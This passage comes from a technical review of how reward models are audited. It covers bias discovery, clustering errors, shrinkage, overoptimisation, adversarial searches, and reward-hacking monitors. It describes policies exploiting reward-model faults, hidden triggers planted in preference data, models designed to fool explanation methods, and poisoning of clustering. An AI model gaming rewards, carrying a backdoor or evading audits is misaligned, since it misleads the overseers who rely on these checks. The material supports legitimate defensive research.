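He and colleagues also look for a reward model's general preferences. They collect the mechanisms for many pairs, remove near-duplicates, cluster the rest by meaning, and have a language model write one broader statement for each cluster. For RM-Mistral-7B, the results include preferences for ordered steps, friendly and validating language, and direct answers without unnecessary commentary.

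The first two of these can conflict, since friendly remarks are often unnecessary commentary. Perhaps the model rewards friendliness in personal conversations and directness in factual ones. Clustering the mechanisms separates kinds of behaviour but not kinds of prompt, so the general statements leave out the information needed to check this. Merging mechanisms also creates a new claim that needs its own test, because ten mechanisms about slightly different kinds of friendliness can each pass on one pair without showing that friendliness in general raises the reward.

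From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues obtained six preferences that a policy might exploit:

- padding that repeats the answer
- formal, prestigious-sounding language
- restating details from the user's prompt
- mentioning related uses that nobody asked about
- more decisive wording than the evidence supports
- precise statements of uncertainty that make the answer look careful

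The paper describes this as discovery without predefined categories. The output format has none, but the explainer's training data included two collections chosen to cover known kinds of reward hacking, which gave it examples of what to look for.

### Using the explanations to change the model

To reduce such biases, He and colleagues took ordinary preference pairs and added one of the unwanted behaviours to the rejected response. They discarded pairs in which the edit had failed or the rejected response was now as good as the chosen one. Further training on the remaining pairs teaches the reward model not to prefer a worse answer because it shows the behaviour.

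Any additional training data might improve a reward model, so they also trained a version on the same amount of ordinary preference data. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, while JudgeBench tests general ability to judge responses:

| Reward model and training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, original | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
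| FsfairX, ordinary data | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX, edited data | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, original | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, ordinary data | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, edited data | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B, original | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B, ordinary data | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B, edited data | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

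On RewardHackBench, FsfairX gained 7.6 points from the edited data and 4.6 from ordinary data, so the explanations account for only about 3 points of the gain. The split is similar for RM-Mistral-7B. The benefit is larger on JudgeBiasBench, where the gain from the edited data exceeded the gain from ordinary data by 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral-7B.

The edited data helped Skywork-V2-1.7B, the strongest of the three models to begin with, little more than ordinary data did. It beat ordinary data by at most 0.4 points on either bias benchmark and did 1.2 points worse on JudgeBench. The model's accuracy on the sycophancy part of RewardHackBench fell from 79.5% to 77.1%. Explanations that are right less than half the time were evidently good enough to improve the other two, fairly weak reward models, because filtering removed many of the bad explanations and training averages over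 the rest.

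## Where examples are few

The methods described so far find patterns that recur across many prompts and responses. They are much less reliable in sparse regions, meaning kinds of prompts or responses with few or no examples in the sample. A group of prompts may have only a handful of members. A property may hardly vary, because nearly every response has it or nearly every response lacks it. Or the sample may contain no examples of a kind of prompt or response. All three problems tend to go unmentioned in the results, but their causes and remedies differ.

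### How clustering loses rare cases

K-means often absorbs a small group into a large one. Suppose each prompt's embedding is a single number, 1,000 ordinary prompts lie evenly between 0 and 10, and nine prompts about funerals lie at 20. Separating the funeral prompts from the rest, as most people would, gives two clusters with a total squared distance to their centres of about 8,300. Cutting the ordinary prompts in half and adding the funeral prompts to the nearer half gives only about 3,500, so k-means, which tries to minimise this total, favours the second division. Any average over the mixed cluster then hides how the reward model treats funeral prompts. The small group would need nearly 50 members here to get its own cluster. Raising k helps only if separating the small group reduces the total at least as much as splitting a large group again.

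A density-based method that requires ten neighbours would instead discard all nine funeral prompts as noise. This is easier to notice than absorption because the researcher can read a sample of the discarded prompts.

A property that rarely varies is hard to detect even with many prompts. If a share p of responses has the property, two independently written responses to the same prompt differ in it with probability 2p(1 − p). Out of 1,000 pairs, about 500 differ if half of all responses have the property, but only about 39 differ if 2% or 98% have it. The difference vectors of those 39 pairs usually end up in clusters that reflect other differences between the responses. A sparse autoencoder with 32 features will probably not learn a feature for a property that differs in so few pairs.

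Clustering groups only the examples in the sample, and its output doesn't show which kinds are missing. K-means will assign a new kind of prompt to the nearest existing cluster, however far away, so that cluster's explanation will seem to cover it.

### Small averages and missing behaviours

Suppose the margins within a group have a standard deviation of 2. The average of n margins then has a standard error of 2/√n, which is 0.67 for nine pairs and 0.1 for 400. The 95% interval is about ±1.5 for nine pairs and ±0.2 for 400. (The interval for nine pairs spans 2.3 standard errors each way instead of the usual 2, because so few pairs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.) An average of +1.5 from nine pairs is therefore barely distinguishable from zero.

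A small group's high average is even weaker evidence if the researcher noticed the group because of that average. If there are 20 groups of nine pairs each and the property has no effect in any of them, the largest of the 20 averages will still typically be about +1.2. Lists of a reward model's strongest preferences by topic therefore tend to have small groups at the top and bottom.

A behaviour that never appears in a sample may still exist. If it occurs in 1% of responses, the probability that 300 random responses all lack it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a behaviour absent from 300 samples may still occur in up to about 1% of responses, or 10,000 times in a million. For n random samples, the upper limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 samples. The limit applies only to the source of the samples. Training changes how a policy writes, so a limit calculated from responses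 collected before training does not apply afterwards.

### Shrinking the estimates for small groups

Shrinkage is a standard correction for noisy group averages. It moves each one towards the overall average, and moves it further if the group is small:

corrected effect = w × group average + (1 − w) × overall average,

w = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance / n).

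The between-group variance measures how much the true effects differ between groups, and the within-group variance how much margins differ within a group. If these are 0.25 and 4, and n is 9, then w = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.44) = 0.36. With an overall average of 0, an observed effect of +1.5 becomes about +0.54. With 400 pairs, the same observed effect would become +1.44.

Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average across all groups, but less accurate for a small group that really is exceptional. If the true effect in a group of nine pairs is +1.5, the corrected figure will typically be near +0.54. This is a bad tradeoff for someone looking for faults, who wants to find the exceptional groups. When shrinkage turns a large effect in a small group into a modest one, it is sensible to collect more pairs from that group.

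The weight also depends on the property. The effect of triple spacing differed by as much as six points between topics, so its between-group variance must be far above 0.25. With a variance of 3, w would be 0.87 for the same nine pairs. Applying the same weight to every property would hide some of the largest real differences between topics.

### Planted biases

Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model to see whether their automatic search would propose them. They chose three properties that a simple program can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", using section headers and using lists. They used the same reward model as both the model under investigation and the judge. For every response with the property, they added a fixed bonus to the investigated model's score and subtracted the same amount from the judge's. They also added random noise to both sets of scores to represent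 everything else that affects a reward.

The amount of noise made surprisingly little difference. For openings like "Sure", the search still proposed relevant attributes when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Wang and colleagues think this means that the language model making the proposals may list whatever stands out in the text, as well as properties that separate high scores from low ones, leaving the later tests to sort good proposals from bad.

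The share of sampled responses with the property mattered much more. The search did best when this share was moderate and worse when it was very low or very high, as the formula 2p(1 − p) would suggest. But each point on the curve comes from only ten trials. Eight successes out of ten would give a 95% interval from 49% to 94%, so the curve shows a rough tendency at most. The points also combine different properties and topics, some of which may be easier to notice.

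Wang and colleagues conclude that their search has probably not missed any obvious and pervasive biases. The test supports this for properties that many responses have and many lack. But the search was poor at proposing properties found in nearly every response, which are the most pervasive.

The test covered only the first round of proposals, and later rounds can reach properties that no sampled response has. The triple spacing result began with a single typo in one response, which led the search to propose spelling errors, then repeated words, extra spaces and finally triple spaces. Spelling errors and repeated words lowered the average reward on the prompts tested by 0.40 and 0.76, so the search evidently didn't apply its rule against disliked attributes strictly. With a stricter rule, or without the typo, it would probably have missed its most surprising finding.

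### One direction, several descriptions

Even a very large dataset leaves out most kinds of text, and this can change what a feature appears to mean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) randomly picked 25 of the 768 numbers, or neurons, in the sentence embeddings of the language model BERT. For each neuron, they looked for a common pattern in the ten sentences with the highest values.

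The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the same BERT model followed a different pattern in each dataset. In Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event. In novels, they were about a character taking an object out of a bag or pocket. Each description fitted its own dataset well.

Neuron 221 wasn't unusual, as the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Two annotators independently found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, which nobody would expect to mean anything in particular. So a coherent set of top examples isn't evidence that a direction is special.

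Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the shape of the embedding space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and the sentences furthest along a direction within that region are often close neighbours. Neighbouring sentences generally share a subject, whatever the direction as a whole represents. The annotators were another source of error. One found 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another found 23 patterns in 40 sets.

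Some directions keep their meaning across datasets. The researchers divided each dataset into five levels by a neuron's value and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from one level to the next. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed this trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets, but chance alone would almost never produce that.

The obvious check for a reward model is to describe each feature separately using two sources, such as LMArena votes and Reddit comments, then test whether each description predicts the feature's activation on the other source. Measuring fidelity on unseen texts from the original source can't reveal the illusion, because those texts come from the same region.

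Sparse autoencoder features may be less prone to the problem than BERT's neurons, since training makes each one active on few texts. But researchers still commonly deduce their meanings from activating examples, as noted in *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automatic descriptions go wrong. It also describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to follow a concept but has arbitrary exceptions that activate another feature. For example, a feature for apologies might be inactive on apologies containing "unfortunately" because a different feature covers that word. The top examples would all be apologies and wouldn't show which apologies the feature misses.

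*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a description can also be accurate yet fit many features. It cites evidence that automatic descriptions score about as well for autoencoders trained on networks with random weights as for those trained on real networks. This resembles Bolukbasi and colleagues' result for random directions.

Finding no feature for a behaviour is weak evidence too. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the layer, the number of features, the sparsity penalty or the dataset may be wrong. An autoencoder trained on text without any funeral prompts could easily lack a feature for condolences even if the reward model treats them specially.

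### Describing groups of errors

A researcher can also collect only the cases a model gets wrong and look for groups among them. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from such groups. Their model detected objects in photographs, but a researcher could group a reward model's disagreements with its raters in the same way.

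The researchers compared two methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, which cluster image embeddings while taking the model's errors into account. A third condition used random errors. Fifteen students with some experience of machine learning each saw 12 groups of 20 images and described, for each group, where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then found other images that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy for the object in general.

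| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Groups from both methods had significantly more images that fitted their descriptions than groups of random errors did, but only Domino's groups led to significantly more correct descriptions. PlaneSpot's groups were as coherent as Domino's, yet about half of the descriptions based on them were wrong. Within the two methods' groups, the number of images that fitted a description also didn't predict whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall.

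Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods select a group's failures and leave out its successes. Suppose a detector misses 30% of stop signs, with or without snow. It would miss the sign in 18 of 60 snowy photographs. A method that looks for errors might return those 18 and two others, and a reader would see a group of snow scenes with a 90% failure rate. The same can happen with preference pairs. If a researcher clusters only the pairs on which the reward model and the raters disagree, every cluster has a disagreement rate of 100%. The researcher has to go back and collect the pairs that fit the cluster's description but on which the model and the raters agree.

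People also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants described each group, and their descriptions all matched for only 25% of the groups from the two methods and all differed for 30%.

Johnson and colleagues could find at least 15 matching images for only 136 of the 180 descriptions, and they excluded the other 44 from their published percentages. Some of those 44 probably described rare situations, where a mistaken description would be hardest to catch.

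### Getting more examples

The most direct remedy for a small group is stratified sampling, which sets the number of examples from each group in advance. Suppose 1% of prompts are about bereavement, the researcher can score 1,000 pairs, and the standard deviation is again 2. A random sample would contain about ten bereavement pairs and give an interval of ±1.4 for that group. Taking 500 pairs from the group and 500 from the rest narrows it to ±0.18. The interval for the overall average, with the groups weighted back to 1% and 99%, widens only from ±0.12 to ±0.17.

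Finding 500 bereavement prompts means searching about 50,000, but a classifier that needs little compute can do that. The researcher also has to know that bereavement is worth separating. Stratified sampling can't help with a group that nobody has thought of, or with one that has only nine examples in the entire log.

Where examples are few, a language model can write more prompts. Prompts from the same scenario tend to produce similar margins, so the number of prompts can overstate how precise the average margin is. If 200 prompts come from five scenarios, 40 from each, and the margins within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the average is only about as precise as one from 41 independent prompts. Adding scenarios improves precision much more than adding prompts to each scenario. The new prompts may also differ in wording from the real ones, so it helps to check that the real examples,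 however few, give similar margins.

When a property rarely varies, editing responses is clearly the best remedy, because the researcher no longer depends on pairs that happen to differ. Wang and colleagues used editing to measure triple spacing on 240 prompts in each topic, although no ordinary response used it. But editing works only after somebody has proposed the property.

Pooling combines several small groups and needs no new data. For example, prompts about funerals, serious illness and job loss could form one group about bad news. Pooling makes the average more stable, but opposite effects in the pooled subjects can cancel out. Shrinkage is a milder form of pooling and has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

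None of these remedies finds a problem in a region that nobody has sampled or imagined. Only enumeration, which means scoring every possible input of a given kind, guarantees that no input of that kind is missed.

### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They did this for ten open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama 3, with vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and others on Google's Gemma 2, with about 256,000. Since all the responses share a prompt, the prompt offset doesn't affect their order.

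The models disagreed considerably, even when they came from the same developer. One developer's Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE", while its Llama-based model chose "freedom". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for groups of people, such as "blacks" and "homosexuals". The researchers suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of the training data.

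In all ten models, most tokens had low scores and a few had much higher ones. In eight, the reward also changed more with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, this pattern reversed on average, although only five models showed the reversal individually.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, though how common a word is has no obvious bearing on whether it is a good answer. Christian and colleagues compare this to people's liking for what is familiar and say that it persists after controlling for sentiment, but their counts are mixed. When they included sentiment, the number of models with a significant effect fell from ten to two for the "best thing" question and from eight to five for the "greatest thing" question. It rose only for the "worst thing" question, from seven to eight. Much of the apparent preference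 for common words in the positive questions may therefore be a preference for positive words, which are more common in English.

The reward models were also compared with people, using rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia subjects they rank higher. The rank correlation between the visitors and a reward model averaged 0.29, compared with 0.55 between two reward models. Out of more than 7,000 subjects, "Black people" ranked about 203rd among visitors and 6,591st on average among the models. The visitors aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and a different question, so the low correlation alone would prove little, but the wording of a question is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

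Enumeration found a penalty that sampling would have missed, because hardly any sample of ordinary responses would contain the name of a social group as an answer to this question. Enumeration doesn't show whether the penalty also applies in full sentences. A researcher could test this with counterfactual pairs, in which the two responses are identical except for the group they mention.

Scoring every possible response is feasible only when responses are very short. With 128,000 tokens there are already about 16 billion two-token answers, and no computer could score every paragraph. Christian and colleagues also used optimisation to look for longer high-scoring answers, but selecting inputs for their scores creates other problems. Their enumeration covered only three questions, so it removed sampling error over responses but almost none over prompts.

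Most of those answers are also unlike anything in the training data. Raters compare explanations, emails and stories, and hardly ever a lone fragment of code with the word "love". The scores show how the network behaves where it had few examples to learn from, which may differ from how it behaves on ordinary responses.

### Values left over from pretraining

When preference data are scarce, the reward may depend heavily on the language model the developer started from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up the difference between "love" and "freedom" using 54 versions of the question and established word lists for two kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual achievement, with words like "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words like "friends" and "love".

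Among the same ten reward models, the Llama-based ones ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. These differences reversed for negative questions, such as what the worst thing ever is. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. For the Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

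The original Llama and Gemma language models showed the same contrast in the probabilities they assigned to the words, before any reward training. To rule out differences in data, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start of training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. This is strong evidence that the starting model causes at least part of the difference.

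It is less clear how long the difference lasts. The abstract calls it "surprisingly durable", and the conclusion says that preference training can't readily overcome such biases. But in the researchers' experiments, training on around 100,000 pairs or more reduced the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, and many developers have far more data. However, reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two existing models also showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although their developer used a training method that deliberately preserves part of the original language model.

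These results resemble shrinkage. With few relevant examples, the reward stays close to the value implied by the starting model, and more data moves it further away. If shrinkage explains the difference between the two families, they should differ less on ordinary, full-length responses, because preference datasets contain many of them. Christian and colleagues haven't tested this, since their word lists only work with one-word answers.

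## Inputs chosen for their high scores

The average reward of a group describes its typical responses, but developers usually use reward models to get high-scoring ones. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. An explanation can correctly describe a group's average reward but miss the few high-scoring responses that these methods select or reinforce.

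Suppose 1 response in 1,000 contains an odd phrase that earns it an undeserved bonus of 5. The group's average rises by only 0.005. Unlike sampling error, this doesn't improve with more data, because 0.005 is the correct answer. If p is the share of such responses, the chance that a set of n responses contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Responses per prompt (n) | Chance of at least one with the bonus |
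|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The bonus also has to be large enough for a response that gets it to outscore the best ordinary response. If ordinary rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 ordinary responses scores about 3.2 above average. A response with a bonus of 5 outscores it about 95% of the time, but one with a bonus of 1 only about 2% of the time.

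Before anyone relies on a reward model to select responses, a researcher can draw as many responses per prompt as the developer plans to, sort them by reward and read the top few. This works for best-of-n sampling, but it can miss responses that the original policy almost never writes and that training can produce.

### What training adds to sampling

Most RLHF training includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The new policy maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between its response probabilities and the original ones. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the ideal solution is

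π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the original policy. A prompt offset multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, so it cancels.

With β = 1, a bonus of 5 multiplies a response's weight by e⁵, or about 148, so the responses with the odd phrase go from 0.1% of the policy's output to 13%. With β = 0.5, they make up 96%. In general, a response type with share p and bonus b accounts for more than half of the output once b/β exceeds log((1 − p)/p), which is about 6.9 here.

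Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the size of a margin matters in training, even though accuracy on preference pairs depends only on its sign. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies.

The formula describes an ideal end point, but real training can only reinforce responses that the policy writes. If a run samples 500,000 responses from an unchanging policy, it has a 99.3% chance of drawing a response that occurs once in 100,000 samples, but only a 0.05% chance of drawing one that occurs once in a billion. Because the policy changes during training, a response that is too rare to be a likely draw at the start can become common if a series of small steps leads to it and each step raises the reward.

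### Overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' rewards kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is called overoptimisation.

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the same design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The gold score again fell late in training, and reversing 25% of the preference labels made it fall more sharply. A follow-up with real preference data, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), found late declines, as judged by GPT-4, in policies built on four language models. A KL penalty reduced the decline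 but also limited how much the policies improved.

Correcting one known bias can have unwanted side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on rewards from Skywork-V2-8B, the model in which Wang and colleagues found the triple-spacing bias. To discourage long answers, they subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. The penalty shortened the answers, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the reward model alone hadn't caused the shift.

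They conclude that the penalty replaced one bias in the policy with another. The penalty may also have reduced hedging directly. Phrases like "I'm not certain, but" add tokens, so a policy trained to be brief might drop them even if the reward model did not score confident answers higher. Scoring the same answers with and without such phrases would help separate the two explanations.

Either way, evaluating the corrected reward model on a fixed set of texts could have missed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, even if the true quality of every text in such a set is known, no score computed on the set can always distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that moved it elsewhere or did harm. This is because the set doesn't show what the new policy will write. Clusters and features from a fixed sample have the same limit, even if they describe that sample faithfully.

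### Searching for bad responses with good scores

Instead of waiting for a policy to find a fault, a researcher can train one to look for it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used two reward models, the target r₁ and a second model r₂. They trained a language model to maximise

r₁(x, y) − λ r₂(x, y), provided that r₁(x, y) > T(x),

where T(x) is the target's average reward for ordinary responses to the prompt. A response below this threshold gets a large penalty. After putting both reward models on the same scale, they tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so the search mostly looks for text that the second model scores very low while the target still scores it above average. In a simulation with a gold model as judge, 93% of the attacks met a strict definition of success. Without the threshold, none did, and with equal weights on the two reward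 models, 16% did.

They then attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the target scored it above an ordinary response but the judge preferred the ordinary one. For comparison, they tried replacing words with synonyms and training an ordinary policy for three times as long as was best for its quality. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Target and method | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
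|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B, synonyms | 20 | 56 | 2 |
| Skywork-Gemma 27B, overlong training | 20 | 32 | 14 |
| Skywork-Gemma 27B, search | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, synonyms | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, overlong training | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, search | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B, synonyms | 18 | 38 | 2 |
| Nemotron 340B, overlong training | 18 | 23 | 19 |
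| Nemotron 340B, search | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The search works, although the introduction's "over 80%" is slightly too high for the largest model. Each target had a different fault. The Skywork model gave high rewards to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B gave them to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others. Ordinary responses almost never have these features, so clustering a sample of them couldn't reveal the faults.

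The 24% for Llama 405B is a reason to be cautious about LLM judges, because people preferred the ordinary response in 83% of the pairs for the same target. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks fool the judges too. If so, an automatic bias search that requires a judge's disapproval, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, could discard real faults of this kind.

Adding about 1,000 of these attacks to the training data as rejected responses made the reward model harder to exploit. Policies trained on it kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary reward model, and its score on RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3 to 84.0. Using more attacks made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were so similar. After two rounds of search and retraining, the search no longer succeeded. This is good evidence that the reward model resists this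 particular search, but the search can't find responses that fool both reward models. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF.

### Using the reward model to guide the search

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, stay closer to text that a policy might write. Their method, REFORM, looks for good responses with low rewards and bad responses with high rewards. For a good response, it starts from a policy trained on the preference data. At each step it takes the k most probable next tokens and chooses the one with the lowest value of

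r(x, text so far plus the token) − α log π(token),

where the second term keeps the text fluent. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would favour improbable tokens.) For a bad response, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and chooses tokens that raise the reward. The reward model has to score unfinished text, which it never learned to do, but earlier work found that such scores are a usable guide.

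REFORM makes these variants for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss. It keeps a variant of the good response if it scores below the original bad one, and a variant of the bad response if it scores above the original good one. It then trains a new reward model on the enlarged dataset. The Anthropic dataset grew from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, and PKU Beavertails from 73,907 to 81,297. Both increases are exactly 10%, which is what two variants per selected pair would add if every variant passed. That would be surprising, since pairs with the lowest loss have the widest margins and should be the hardest to reverse. Either REFORM repeated the search until it found variants that passed, or the totals include variants that didn't.

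Pathmanathan and Huang tested the new reward models on responses with padding, repeated phrases, misspelled harmful words and capitalised harmful words. The abstract of the conference version, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), reports an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45%. Results for capitalisation got slightly worse. On unaltered test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on Beavertails. With 512 test pairs per dataset, those drops are about three and nine pairs, too few to show a real loss.

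REFORM assumes that a policy trained on good responses keeps writing good ones while the search steers it towards low rewards. If the steering makes a response worse, the low reward is correct, and training on that example teaches the reward model a mistake. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check samples for this, but added the variants without human review. They acknowledge that REFORM finds failures but not the reasons for them. Clustering the failures could suggest reasons if the researcher also collects similar responses that the reward model scores correctly.

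### Altered preference data

Someone who can change a reward model's training pairs can deliberately teach it to favour responses that contain a rare signal, called a trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. If the sample contains no examples of the trigger, an explanation of the reward model could be right about every text in the sample and still miss this fault.

A small share of altered data can change a reward model, as *SAFER* showed by reversing pairs. That change was visible on an ordinary benchmark, but a hidden trigger would be harder to notice. A developer who records who supplied each pair can retrain without one supplier's data and look for large changes in individual rewards. The two models may still agree on every text the developer tries, so this check could miss a trigger.

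### Misleading the explanation

An explanation can also fail because someone designed the model to produce a misleading one. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, make many altered copies of an input and measure how the model's output changes. These copies often look unlike real data, so in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that recognised them. Such a classifier could decide by race on real records but use a harmless feature on the copies, so the explanation attributed its decisions to the harmless feature.

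Their classifiers worked on tables of data about people, so the experiments don't show that the same attack works on a reward model. But rewriting tests also score texts that ordinary users and policies didn't write, and language models leave recognisable patterns in text they edit. A developer who wanted a reward model to pass such tests could therefore try to make it treat rewritten responses differently. To guard against this, an auditor can check whether the effects measured on rewrites also predict the margins between the policy's unedited responses.

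A different kind of attack targets clustering by adding items to the data to change the groups. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2013), by Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, tested this on malware samples and handwritten digits, using hierarchical clustering that measures the distance between groups by their nearest members. A fairly small share of added items could spoil the whole grouping, and an attacker could also disguise an item so that it joined an existing group.

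Suppose one group of prompts lies between 0 and 1 on a line, another lies between 5 and 6, and the analyst merges groups less than 1.5 apart. Adding prompts at 2, 3 and 4 joins the two groups. With k-means, a single distant prompt can merge two groups. Given 100 prompts at 0, 100 at 10 and k = 2, k-means finds the two groups. If somebody adds one prompt at 100, the lowest total squared distance comes from giving that prompt its own cluster and merging the other 200. Any opposite effects in the two original groups would then cancel in the average.

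Those experiments didn't involve reward models either. Many embedding models scale every embedding to the same length, so no single text can be as far away as in the k-means example. But the bridge of three prompts needs no distant points, and anyone can add prompts to a public chat log. Removing near-duplicates, limiting how many prompts each user contributes and repeating the analysis on random subsets all make such attacks harder.

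### Clusters as an alarm

Selection for high scores is a reason to distrust clusters, but Miao and colleagues also use clusters to detect it. If a policy has found an exploit, many of its responses may start to share something the original policy's responses lacked, and they could form a new cluster.

Their reward model, InfoRM, adds an information bottleneck. It first turns each prompt and response into a short list of numbers, the latent representation, and computes the reward only from those. Training rewards correct predictions of the raters' choices and penalises other information in the latent representation. Miao and colleagues then calculate a cluster separation index (CSI) from the policy's responses:

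1. A density-based algorithm groups the latent representations of the policy's responses into clusters C₁, C₂ and so on.
2. For each cluster, they compute the average position cᵢ and its distance dᵢ to the nearest response from the original policy.
3. They weight each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and add up the results:

CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| dᵢ.

For example, if all 100 responses are in one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 50. If ten move to a new cluster at a distance of 8, the index becomes 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 8 = 125. The index is a total, so comparisons over time need the same number of responses. If it ignores the isolated points that density-based clustering leaves out, a new exploit won't affect it until enough responses share the exploit to form a cluster.

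When the researchers trained a policy on an ordinary reward model and monitored it with InfoRM, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Outliers appeared in plots of the latent representations at the same time, and the researchers found the same pattern on 16 datasets. GPT-4 labelled most of the outliers as reward hacking, but it worked from a list of known kinds, such as excessive caution, repetition and answers that miss the question, so its labels are weak evidence about unfamiliar exploits. The index also depends on InfoRM's bottleneck. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's hidden states often weren't exploits, so a developer would have to train an InfoRM model to use as a monitor.

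The 2025 version replaces the index with the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)],

where s is the latent representation of a response, and μ and Σ are the average and covariance matrix of the original policy's responses. The distance counts a deviation as larger if ordinary responses vary little in that direction. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 along the first number and 1 along the second, with an average of (0, 0) and no correlation. A response at (10, 0) has an ordinary Euclidean distance of 10 but a Mahalanobis distance of 1. For one at (0, 5), both distances are 5, so the second response is the more unusual one.

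In a comparison on one policy and one dataset, Miao and colleagues found that only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked responses from the rest. This is a reason to doubt the older index, which uses Euclidean distance, although that index measures from cluster centres to the nearest original response rather than to the average.

They flag a response if a distance that large would have a probability below 1% under a normal distribution, and track the share of flagged responses during training. In principle, about 1% of ordinary responses should be flagged. But they first remove the most unusual of the original responses to make the distribution look more normal. The remaining responses vary less than the full set, so the real rate of false alarms could be higher.

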